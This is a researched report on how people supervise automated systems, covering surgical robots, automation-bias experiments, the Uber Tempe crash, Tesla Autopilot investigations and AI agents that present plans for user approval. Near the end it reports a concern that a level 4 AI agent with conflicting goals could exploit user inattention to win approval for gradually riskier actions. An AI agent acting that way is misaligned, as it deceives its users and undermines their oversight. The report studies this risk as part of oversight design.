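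The surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to set each phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, and cutting. The robot completed three of the four operations, taking 15 to 34 seconds under its own control. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

Yee and colleagues had intended software to set the phase, but in the live rabbits its choice matched the surgeon's on only 24.6% of the control steps. In an earlier test on a dead rabbit, the software had typically jumped to the final phase, cutting, within about 11 seconds. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with the software's estimate reduced the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%. The surgeon's keypress therefore made a real difference to the robot's behavior. A distracted surgeon would also have delayed the cut, whereas SRT-H carries on when its supervisor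 is distracted.

The check at handover was less convincing. The surgeon compared the starting position with the range in the demonstrations, and in two of the three completed operations only four of six measurements were within it. The surgeon went ahead, and both operations succeeded, so the range may have been too strict. In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over one arm with its joints in an awkward configuration. An automatic limit stopped the arm before the learned policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The surgeon's check had not prevented this problem, but it may not have covered the arm's joints.

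These experiments also give two reasons for caution about SRT-H. Training first on dead rabbits gave almost no benefit once the team had enough recordings from live ones, so skill on dead tissue may not carry over to patients. Accuracy on recordings was also a poor guide to safety. As the team let more of the image-processing network adapt during training, average error on recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs that put dangerous strain on the port rose from 6% to 69%. A figure like SRT-H's 97% therefore can't replace a test of the whole robot.

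### No detection rate, and no patients yet

Neither experiment measured how often or how fast surgeons notice a learned robot's errors, because nobody had to interrupt SRT-H in its eight operations or the rabbit robot in the three it completed. The recordings that Hansen and colleagues published could provide a first estimate. Surgeons could watch some of the 5,155 recovery demonstrations mixed in with normal ones and press a button whenever a tool was out of place. This test would probably overestimate how well they notice errors, because the tool is already in the wrong position when the recording starts. In an operation, the error would develop during a movement that had looked fine until then.

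No robot of this kind appears to have operated on a patient by early 2026. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies published up to March 2026, including studies of imitation learning. It found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) operating autonomously on a living person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or tests designed around regulations.

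Krieger said in 2025 that his team would move on to live pigs and then design a first human study. He expects simpler functions, such as suction and holding tissue, to reach hospitals sooner. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* tests this kind of robotic assistance in simulated gallbladder surgery, while the surgeon continues to operate. The surgeon works on the tissue the robot is holding, so they should easily notice if the robot pulls it badly.

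Krieger wants the surgeon to watch the robot during longer stretches of an operation and intervene if necessary. He gives the example of surgery late in the day, when the surgeon might be tired. A tired surgeon may well sew or clip less accurately than a robot, but fatigue also makes it harder to keep watching a machine that rarely fails, and the surgeon would have only seconds to notice a failure.

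## Laboratory experiments on people who supervise automation

No one has measured how often supervisors catch the errors of any surgical robot described so far. Psychologists have come closer to measuring this, mostly with students and simulated machines. In a laboratory, they can give people the same task at several levels of automation, make the machine fail on purpose, and compare the results.

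Researchers have studied two kinds of automation failure. In one, the machine stops working and the person has to do the job by hand, as when a surgeon takes over from a stalled robot. In the other, the machine keeps working but gives a wrong answer that the person has to notice, as when a surgeon is asked to approve a bad plan.

### Ten levels in a simulated control task

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was going on) took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing,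 since reading a decision takes less mental work than reaching one.

Kaber and Endsley then compared ten levels of automation in one experiment, reported in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) and at greater length in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty students watched colored boxes move towards the center of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the center. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy.

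Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about the state of the task. The levels divide the work into the same four functions that the IEC later used for medical robots. The person and the computer shared the monitoring at every level except the first and last.

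| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| 2, action support | Person | Person | Both | Many boxes handled |
| 3, batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many boxes handled, poor recovery |
| 4, shared control | Both | Person | Both | Fewer handled than on 2 and 3 |
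| 5, decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Fewer handled than on 2 and 3 |
| 6, blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Fewer handled than on 2 and 3, better understanding |
| 7, rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Few boxes missed |
| 8, automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few missed, poor recovery, better understanding |
| 9, supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |
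| 10, full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |

The students handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out, but they missed the fewest boxes at levels 7 and 8, where the computer did some or all of the planning.

Recovery from failures was poor at levels 3 and 8, but it did not get steadily worse as automation increased. These two levels are far apart on the scale, but both let students line up boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were concentrating on future boxes and ignored the failure in front of them. A surgeon who used the robot's sewing time to prepare for the next phase of an operation could miss a failure in the same way.

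Level 7 is the closest to choosing among a robot's plans, because the computer generates the options and the person picks one. The students did not perform significantly differently there than on level 9, where the computer also picked the option, so letting them choose added no measurable benefit, much like the choice between STAR's two stitching plans. But the experiment didn't include deliberately bad options, so it could not show whether the students would have rejected one. Thirty students is also a very small sample for comparing ten levels.

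### Eighteen experiments together

The experiments on levels are mostly small, and their results conflict. For example, Kaber and Endsley found better understanding at some of the highest levels, whereas the navigation experiment linked automation to a loss of awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis that three of them published with Huiyang Li in 2014. It pooled the results of 18 experiments and found that, overall, more automation helps while the machine works but does more harm when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

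The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how closely each outcome followed that ranking, using a correlation that runs from −1 to +1. If performance improves with every increase in automation, the correlation is +1. If an experiment has three conditions, and performance is significantly better in the most automated one but doesn't differ significantly between the other two, the correlation is about +0.82.

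| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The result for routine performance is the most secure. The workload result, where a negative number means less effort, fell short of statistical significance, and the situation awareness result only just reached it. The method also treats a huge significant difference the same as a modest one, and it counts any nonsignificant difference as a tie, which can hide a real effect in a small experiment.

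Six of the experiments compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In these, the average correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for recovery. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation, just as people remember words better when they have produced them themselves. Someone who no longer has to choose is therefore less prepared when the automation fails.

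A person who only approves a machine's plan no longer selects the action. When software marks the edges of a wound and the surgeon decides where the stitches go, the surgeon still selects the action. If the software also proposes the stitches, the surgeon can only accept or reject its selection. HYDROS software does part of the mapping, so the surgeon using it is at least partly approving a plan the machine selected.

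However, the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery (with correlations of −0.82 and −1), and the same three Berlin researchers ran both. The boundary plausibly matters, but two experiments are not enough to establish how much.

### When the machine gives wrong advice

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of those two experiments, in which the most automated condition was a form of plan approval. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve or a sensor, they had to find the cause and order the right repair. During the one-minute repair, they controlled the affected part by hand. They also had two side tasks, one of which was to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

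Some students worked without help, and the rest had one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the necessary actions, which the student then carried out. The third diagnosed the fault, listed the actions, and carried them out once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. The students could check any diagnosis against the system's readings, but they had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. For most faults, verifying the diagnosis took two to four readings.

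All three aids improved performance and reduced workload. Only students with the third aid had trouble working by hand afterwards, which fits the lumberjack effect. But automation bias appeared with all of them and did not depend on how much the aid did. This suggests that a surgeon who carried out the plan by hand would keep the ability to take over but would be no more likely to question a wrong diagnosis.

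In two earlier studies with essentially the same task, the aid gave a diagnosis and recommended steps, and at one point the diagnosis was wrong. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in one study and 75% in the other. These were in effect seeded-error tests, with detection rates of 79% and 25%. The level of automation was the same in both studies, so a hospital can't predict its detection rate from that level alone.

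Most people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly. Only a minority of those who looked at all the necessary readings still accepted it. The main problem was therefore inattention, rather than people weighing the evidence and trusting the machine more.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that the errors could have three causes. Some people don't check all the readings, some see a reading that contradicts the machine and dismiss it, and others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. The last group is a problem for anyone verifying oversight from computer logs, because a log can show that a surgeon opened the scan before approving the plan, but not that the surgeon noticed what was wrong.

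### Wrong advice to pilots

Professionals also follow wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, who tested how pilots respond when ice forms on an aircraft in flight. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. With either aid, pilots made many more correct decisions when it was right but did worse than without any aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that the advice didn't fit.

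The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action. Rovira and colleagues found the same for military command decisions, where wrong advice did the most damage when the aid named a specific decision as the best one. These results agree with the boundary in the meta-analysis but conflict with the capsule experiment, in which the bias was similar on both sides of that boundary. The pilots had to respond to an emergency in flight, whereas the students could call up every reading they needed. Perhaps people rely more on a recommendation when it is harder to check, but none of the experiments settles this.

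Another experiment on the capsule task, by Lorenz and colleagues, compared an aid that recommended actions for approval with one that carried them out unless the person objected within a fixed time. These are levels 4 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. People with the veto aid spent more time checking the diagnosis and did better by hand after the automation broke down. Giving people only a veto may therefore make some of them more careful, contrary to what one would expect from the list. But the two groups worked under different time pressure and improved with practice, so Manzey and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret.

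### What might help people notice

The best-supported remedy in these studies is to let people see the machine fail. Participants who had experienced a failure of the aid, such as during training, relied on it less blindly than those who had not, even if they had been told it could fail. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure affects behavior more strongly than a period of reliable help. So a hospital that planted errors in practice plans would be training its surgeons as well as testing them. But a surgeon who has just caught a planted error may start to see errors where there are none and reject sound plans.

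A second approach is to make checking easier. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested one way to do this with licensed nuclear crews. Under the principle of automation transparency, the display should directly show what the automation is doing, what it is for and what it can do. The hoped-for benefits include better understanding and more appropriate trust. A surgical screen could show the measurements behind each stitch next to the live image, so the surgeon doesn't have to search for them. That should help people who would otherwise not look, but it can't do much for people who look but don't take in what they see.

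A more demanding remedy is to have the surgeon record a judgement first. Before seeing the robot's plan, the surgeon would mark roughly where the first and last stitches should go, and the software would then highlight any difference. The surgeon would again be choosing at least part of the plan, and a disagreement would be hard to overlook. This would also take up some of the time the robot was supposed to save. The capsule-task experiments did not test this remedy, so the case for it rests on the general finding that people stay more aware when they choose for themselves.

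### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Greg Jamieson, an engineer in Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher in Norway, doubt that these results apply to skilled professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), they point out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments tested anyone other than students. One of the four found that more automation made routine performance worse, two found no relationship, and the icing experiment with pilots found the expected benefit. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after a failure, and it found no effect of automation.

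In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed four studies from full-scale simulators of nuclear power plants.

- In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with failures. Experts identified 17 moments when the operators had probably lost touch with the process and examined each one. The expected decline in performance was absent.
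- In a 1998 study, experts had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this by counting and timing what the automatic devices did. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification.
- In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers and not licensed operators.
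- In a second 2002 experiment, licensed crews worked through procedures with four degrees of computer support.

The last experiment became the center of the dispute after Jamieson and Skraaning published it as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The crews' situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Their workload and handling of failures also did not change as it predicts.

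Wickens and colleagues raise five objections. The most important is that the computer support never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and the support may well have helped the crews deal with it. To measure awareness, Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators which readings were important, when they should have asked what the readings were. Eight crews took part, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The study did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure. Finally, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

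In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning respond to each objection and stand by their sceptical conclusion. But the objections seem strong enough to keep the experiment from refuting the lumberjack effect.

But the experiment is still relevant to surgery, where a robot can follow a sound plan exactly while something else goes wrong, such as the bone shifting or a vessel starting to bleed. The stuck valve was a problem of this kind, and more automation did not measurably impair the crews' response to it. That is mildly reassuring about experienced teams, but it doesn't show whether they would reject a bad plan.

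### Whether to keep the levels

The objection to levels predates this dispute. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy as a framework for unmanned systems. It argued that they lead designers to focus on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together.

Jamieson and Skraaning add examples from industry. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, but gave this up after some experience because pilots switch functions such as the autopilot and automatic throttle on and off in combinations that have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

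They also argue that levels lead designers to consider only how much to automate. Designers then overlook whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and which crew member should communicate with it. An operating team must similarly decide who reads a robot's warnings, and the robot's level of autonomy doesn't determine that.

David Kaber, who helped devise the ten-level scale, agrees that individual experiments have given inconsistent results but wants to improve the levels instead of dropping them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019), he calls for descriptions of how people respond at each level, from which researchers could build more detailed frameworks. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he also thinks designers should not abandon the levels without a replacement. They reply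 that a model that predicts poorly is of little use, however convenient it is, and that more detail won't help if the concept is wrong.

Wickens's position in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) is closer to Kaber's. He argues that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer some concerns about its value for design.

Part of the disagreement is about what the levels are for. They describe who plans, selects and acts, which allowed researchers to compare the three aids on the space capsule and discover that only one caused trouble after a breakdown. They are much less useful for predicting how safe a system will be, because the two detection rates were far apart with the same kind of aid.

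Kaber uses the levels for automated cars as his example of a scale worth refining. Jamieson and Skraaning call that scale a simplified abstraction that interested parties agreed on, and note that it excludes emergency braking even though it is supposed to cover control of the car's speed. They leave open whether it will work better on the road than the earlier scales did in aviation and drilling.

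## Drivers who supervise partly automated cars

Far more people supervise partly automated cars than surgical robots, and when a car crashes, investigators can often use cameras and data logs to find out what the driver was doing. The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and served as the model for the medical one. The table follows the society's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

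| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warns or brakes in an emergency at most | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road constantly and intervenes |
| 3, conditional | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May look away but must take over when asked |
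| 4, high | Does the same and can reach a safe stop unaided | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5, full | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the driver must monitor both the road and the car. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving. At level 3, the car monitors the road and the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who can read or watch a film but must respond to a request to take over. In surgery, level 3 means that a person selects or approves the robot's strategy.

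### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber intended the car to drive itself on mapped routes, which the NTSB equates with level 4. But the system was unfinished, so an operator had to do the job of a level 2 driver, watching the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

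| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", never expects her to cross the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
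| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, holds back braking for one second | Looking down, raises her eyes about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

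The system tracked the woman for more than four seconds without determining her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also was not designed to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognise the danger and take over, but the car gave her no signal that the delay had begun. When the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from the woman (0.2 seconds at 40.5 mph). Even then, the system would not brake hard, because it did so only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

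The operator streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator had the training, a clear view and working brakes, so her main failure was inattention.

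She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

Uber had also removed several protections that would have mattered when an operator stopped watching:

- About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. The second had recorded unusual events but could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.
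- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
- It had a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. In less than a year, it had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy, so it had reason to know about the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos.

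The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so Volvo's system might have performed worse on the night of the crash. But Uber relied mainly on a person to protect against errors it expected the car to make, and didn't check whether that person was watching.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not decide legal liability, and prosecutors concluded in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The operator was later charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The criminal penalty therefore fell on the last person able to prevent the crash, as theories of misplaced blame would predict.

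When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to save her without relying on the operator.

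### Ordinary drivers and Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system that steers the car and controls its speed. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated it from 2021 to 2024. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because the cause was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant.

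In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal. In 109 of the 211, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
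| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these drivers therefore had at least five seconds to react, longer than an attentive operator would have had in Tempe. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so they passed the car's check while supervising in name only.

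Like the FDA's reports of harm, these figures leave out successful interventions, so they do not give a detection rate. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate. Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to American police.

NHTSA attributed part of the problem to the design. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering and then stopped steering, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the driver was not in control. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

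In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the controls on driver attention. Teslarati reported that the recall used a software update which, among other measures, suspended drivers from using the automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

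It is less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. We can't tell from 20 crashes among two million cars whether the update reduced crashes without comparing distances driven, but an attention check that an inattentive driver can turn off is clearly a weak safeguard.

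Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some drivers can still get past the checks. In 2026, NHTSA was also running two investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires an attentive driver. One concerns traffic violations and the other poor visibility, in which the system may fail to detect problems or warn the driver. In June 2026, NHTSA began investigating a crash in which a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Texas and killed a woman, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

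### Whether attention checks help

Drivers tend to become less attentive as they get used to a level 2 system. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, gave volunteers cars with driver assistance for a month. By the end, those using Volvo's level 2 system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Each car model had only ten drivers, but the trend matches what the NTSB found in Tempe.

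Reminders also appear to change this behaviour. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, followed 14 drivers who used Autopilot for a month. They usually responded to the first reminder, and warnings escalated less often over time. But the drivers also learned the timing of the reminders and did other things more often in between, so better compliance with the system did not necessarily mean better supervision of it.

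In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) describe an experiment very close to a seeded-error test. They had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it drove towards a stationary car or a bag that it would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. The drivers' detection rate was therefore about 72%, which is far better than nothing but poor for an obstacle in plain view.

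The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, probably because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera can't detect what a driver expects, so attention monitoring is much less likely to help these drivers than to help one who is watching television, as the driver in Tempe was.

### Ten seconds at motorway speed

A level 3 car is supposed to avoid this problem by signalling the driver to take over. Many countries use United Nations Regulation 157 to approve level 3 systems for motorways. Under this regulation, if the driver does not respond, the car must keep driving for at least 10 seconds after the signal before it begins to stop by itself. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the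 driver.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled results from 129 studies. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automation, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a device such as a phone and responded faster in urgent situations.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres per second. The time available can be compared with the time needed at each level:

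- **Level 3, with a request:** In 10 seconds, the car covers 361 metres. An average driver takes over after 2.7 seconds and 98 metres, which leaves 7.3 seconds before the car would begin to stop.
- **Level 2, without a warning:** A stationary obstacle becomes visible 5 seconds ahead, at 181 metres. With firm braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 36.1² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 82 metres, to stop. The driver has the other 99 metres, or 2.7 seconds, to notice the obstacle and begin braking.

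A level 2 driver has to respond without a prompt in about the time an average driver in the pooled studies needed to take over. Looking at a phone for three seconds would use up all of that time. A level 3 driver has much more time, as long as the car detects that the driver needs to take over.

Even 10 seconds may not be enough for the driver to understand the situation. Takeover time is usually measured until the driver first steers, brakes or switches off the automation, and someone can grab the wheel before knowing what is in the next lane. Responding quickly could even make things worse, because it ends the car's control before the driver is ready to take over. The slowest average takeover time in the pooled studies was nearly 20 seconds, and the car would have started to stop well before then. The automatic stop protects a driver who has fallen asleep, but a car standing in a motorway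 lane is also a hazard. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 revision of the SAE standard clarified that a level 3 system may have an automatic fallback like this.

### Makers retreat from level 3

Mercedes and BMW were the first companies to sell level 3 cars in Europe, but by late 2026 both were withdrawing the feature. BMW does not offer it on the updated 7 Series because demand was weak, but is still developing it (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes has dropped it from new cars in the US and expects fully autonomous cars no earlier than 2030, according to the Ukrainian site Auto24 (*Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*). Stellantis announced a level 3 system in 2025 but shelved it before release, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网 (2026, *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉*).

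The reasons are largely commercial. 凤凰网 cites an analysis that level 3 works in too few places, costs too much and gets too little use. A manufacturer that lets the driver look away also takes on part of the responsibility, so it must pay for more testing and backup systems and accept more legal risk. At level 2, the driver remains responsible for supervising the car.

Manufacturers are therefore skipping level 3, but not all of the middle levels. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes driver assistance taking on more tasks while driverless robotaxis also advance. Mercedes, for example, plans to introduce hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h in Germany at the end of 2026 and in the US during 2027, according to Ashby (2026) in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*. A second system, due in the first half of 2027, will also handle junctions, traffic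 lights and dense city traffic.

Drivers using the motorway system must always be ready to take over. The car will do nearly everything a level 3 car does, but the driver is not allowed to look away and is not guaranteed 10 seconds to respond. City driving is slower, which shortens braking distances, but a pedestrian can step out from behind a parked van without warning.

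## AI agents that show the user a plan first

Many AI agents write out a plan in ordinary language before they act, so the user has something to check in advance, whereas the driver of a partly automated car can only watch the road. An AI agent is software that uses AI models to take actions, such as clicking through a website or running code, but no stricter definition is accepted by everyone. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI emphasises completing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process.

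### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user.

| Level and role | Who plans | What the user can do | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | User | Direct all the work and call on the agent for help | How much short-term planning the agent should do, and how it can recognise a choice that depends on the user's preferences |
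| 2, collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide up the work, take over at any time | How to divide the work well and hand it over smoothly |
| 3, consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Comment on the plan, pause the agent, request changes | When to consult the user, and what to do if one change forces many others |
| 4, approver | Agent | Supply passwords, clear obstacles, approve consequential actions | How to prevent rubber-stamping, and how the agent can tell which actions are consequential |
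| 5, observer | Agent | Read the log and shut everything down | What to show the user, and how the off-switch should work |

A level 4 agent shows its plan and starts work without waiting for approval, so calling its user an "approver" is a little misleading. The agent stops only for obstacles and for certain actions, which the user can list in advance. A level 3 agent revises its plan until its user, the "consultant", is satisfied, and it also asks for everything a level 4 agent would ask for. But unlike a collaborator, a consultant may be unable to edit the agent's work directly or take over from it.

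Feng and colleagues are also concerned that, at level 4, an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could exploit the user's inattention and gradually obtain approval for riskier actions. They leave open how to detect this.

### Autonomy apart from capability

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without the user. They separate this from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which depends on the tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every step. Johnson and colleagues made a similar distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness in robots.

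Companies can restrict a strong agent by rating its capability separately from the autonomy they allow it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from a large enterprise, uses the capability rating to inform the allowed level of autonomy, but not to determine it.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would specify the highest level an agent may operate at, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, with evidence that it stays at or below that level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A developer that later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database, would need to renew the certificate.

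Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's level by first running it alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise a person helps a little more in each round, first by approving actions and then by giving advice, until the agent succeeds. This method again partly measures capability. An agent that books the wrong hotel without asking would fail the first round and might receive a lower level, even though nothing prevents it from acting alone. A certifier would also have to check directly whether the agent stops and asks when it should.

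Even an accurate certificate would describe only the agent's behavior, not the user's. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level 4 agent can earn money by itself after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that needs no approval. They propose both the certificates and the test but do not try out either in their essay.

### Booking a trip at levels 3 and 4

Suppose a user asks an agent to book and pay for a trip to Japan from 1 to 7 October, with a visit to the deer park in Nara on 4 October and no hotel over 10,000 yen a night. At the consultant level, the agent shows its plan, waits for changes, asks which itinerary the user prefers, and asks again before paying. At the approver level, it shows the plan, chooses the itinerary itself, and asks only before paying.

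| Error | Consultant | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| The plan omits Nara | Can catch it in the plan | Can catch it by reading the plan unprompted, or in a detailed payment request |
| The plan is right, but the agent prefers an itinerary with Nara on 5 October | Can catch it when choosing the itinerary | Can catch it only if the payment request shows the dates |
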